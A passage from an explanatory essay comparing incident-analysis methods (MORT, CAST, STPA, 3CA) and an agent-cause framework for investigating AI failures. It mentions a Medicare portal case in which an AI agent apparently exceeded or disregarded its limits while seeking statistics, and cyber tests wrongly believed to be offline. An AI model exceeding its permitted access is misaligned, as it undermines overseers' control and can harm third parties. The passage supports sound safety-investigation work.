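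In CAST, the analyst uses the same kind of diagram to explain an accident. For the misconfigured cyber tests, the diagram would show Anthropic giving Irregular a specification and Irregular running the test environment, with transcripts and network logs as the feedback. The analyst would see that Anthropic sampled transcripts too late to correct its false belief that the test was offline. The diagram shows more clearly than MORT's two red inspection boxes how the companies' failures were connected.

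Defenders of MORT can reply that its fixed list helps analysts catch omissions. If no one at the company was responsible for confirming isolation, a control diagram may leave out that role too, whereas MA2 prompts the analyst to ask about it.

But CAST can also reveal omissions. The team that applied it to a 2014 accident at a Shell plant in Moerdijk told Allford and Wood that the analysis raised many questions the accident report didn't answer. The team could only speculate about the reasons for some of the weaknesses it saw in Shell's safety culture. MORT's list also covers only what its designers anticipated, and it has no box for a model's training data or for a contractor shared by competing developers.

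A long list can also make people work mechanically. Kingston and colleagues found that the tabular worksheet for 3CA gave some users a "form filling" mentality that interrupted their thinking. They replaced it with a graphical sheet after nine months of trials with about 200 users. MORT has far more items than 3CA, so its users are probably at greater risk of working this way.

### Choosing a method

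MORT and CAST cover broadly similar levels of an organisation. In the European exercise, the teams rated MORT as covering everything from the work itself to the company, and CAST as covering staff to the company. The MORT analysis took weeks, while the CAST analysis took days. This comparison is only a rough guide, because different teams made the estimates and studied different accidents.

MORT suits investigators who have access to internal records and need to find out whether a responsibility was missing, a repair was late or a manager had accepted a risk. It is less suited to a quick outside review because most of the M branch would stay blue (too little information to judge). CAST is a better choice when several organisations controlled the system together or when every component seems to have worked as intended. Before a launch, STPA can expose unsafe interactions between a model, its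 tools and its operators, while MORT's appraisal version can check whether the developer's management is ready.

Neither MORT nor CAST was designed to explain why an AI agent took a particular action. Ezell and colleagues provide a framework for this that sorts causes into three groups. System factors come from the agent's development and include its training data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors include the task, the available tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

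In the Medicare portal case, an investigator could use this framework to ask whether the request for hard-to-find statistics was unclear, whether the agent had more network access than it needed, and whether it misunderstood its limits or disregarded them. The answers would help fill in SB1 and SB2, but the investigator would still need MORT to find out who approved the test and whether anyone accepted its risks.

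Sklet recommends combining several methods in a complex investigation, with at least one team member who knows the methods well enough to choose among them. For a serious failure at an AI developer, the team could start with a timeline and an ETBA table, and use the agent framework if an agent was involved. It could then draw a control diagram to show how the organisations interacted, and use MORT to look for anything missing from the diagram.

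AI companies may not give staff time for this. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies in 2022 about STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers score the ways each component could fail. They concluded that both methods could give structure to the companies' risk assessments but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The practitioners gave only first impressions, so the interviews don't show how well either method works in practice.

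3CA is more realistic than MORT for a minor incident. Kingston and colleagues estimate that each significant event takes 30 to 60 minutes to analyse, and that a typical session with two or three events takes half a day. If the session suggests that a manager knew about the danger beforehand, the team can use MORT to examine the relevant part of management.
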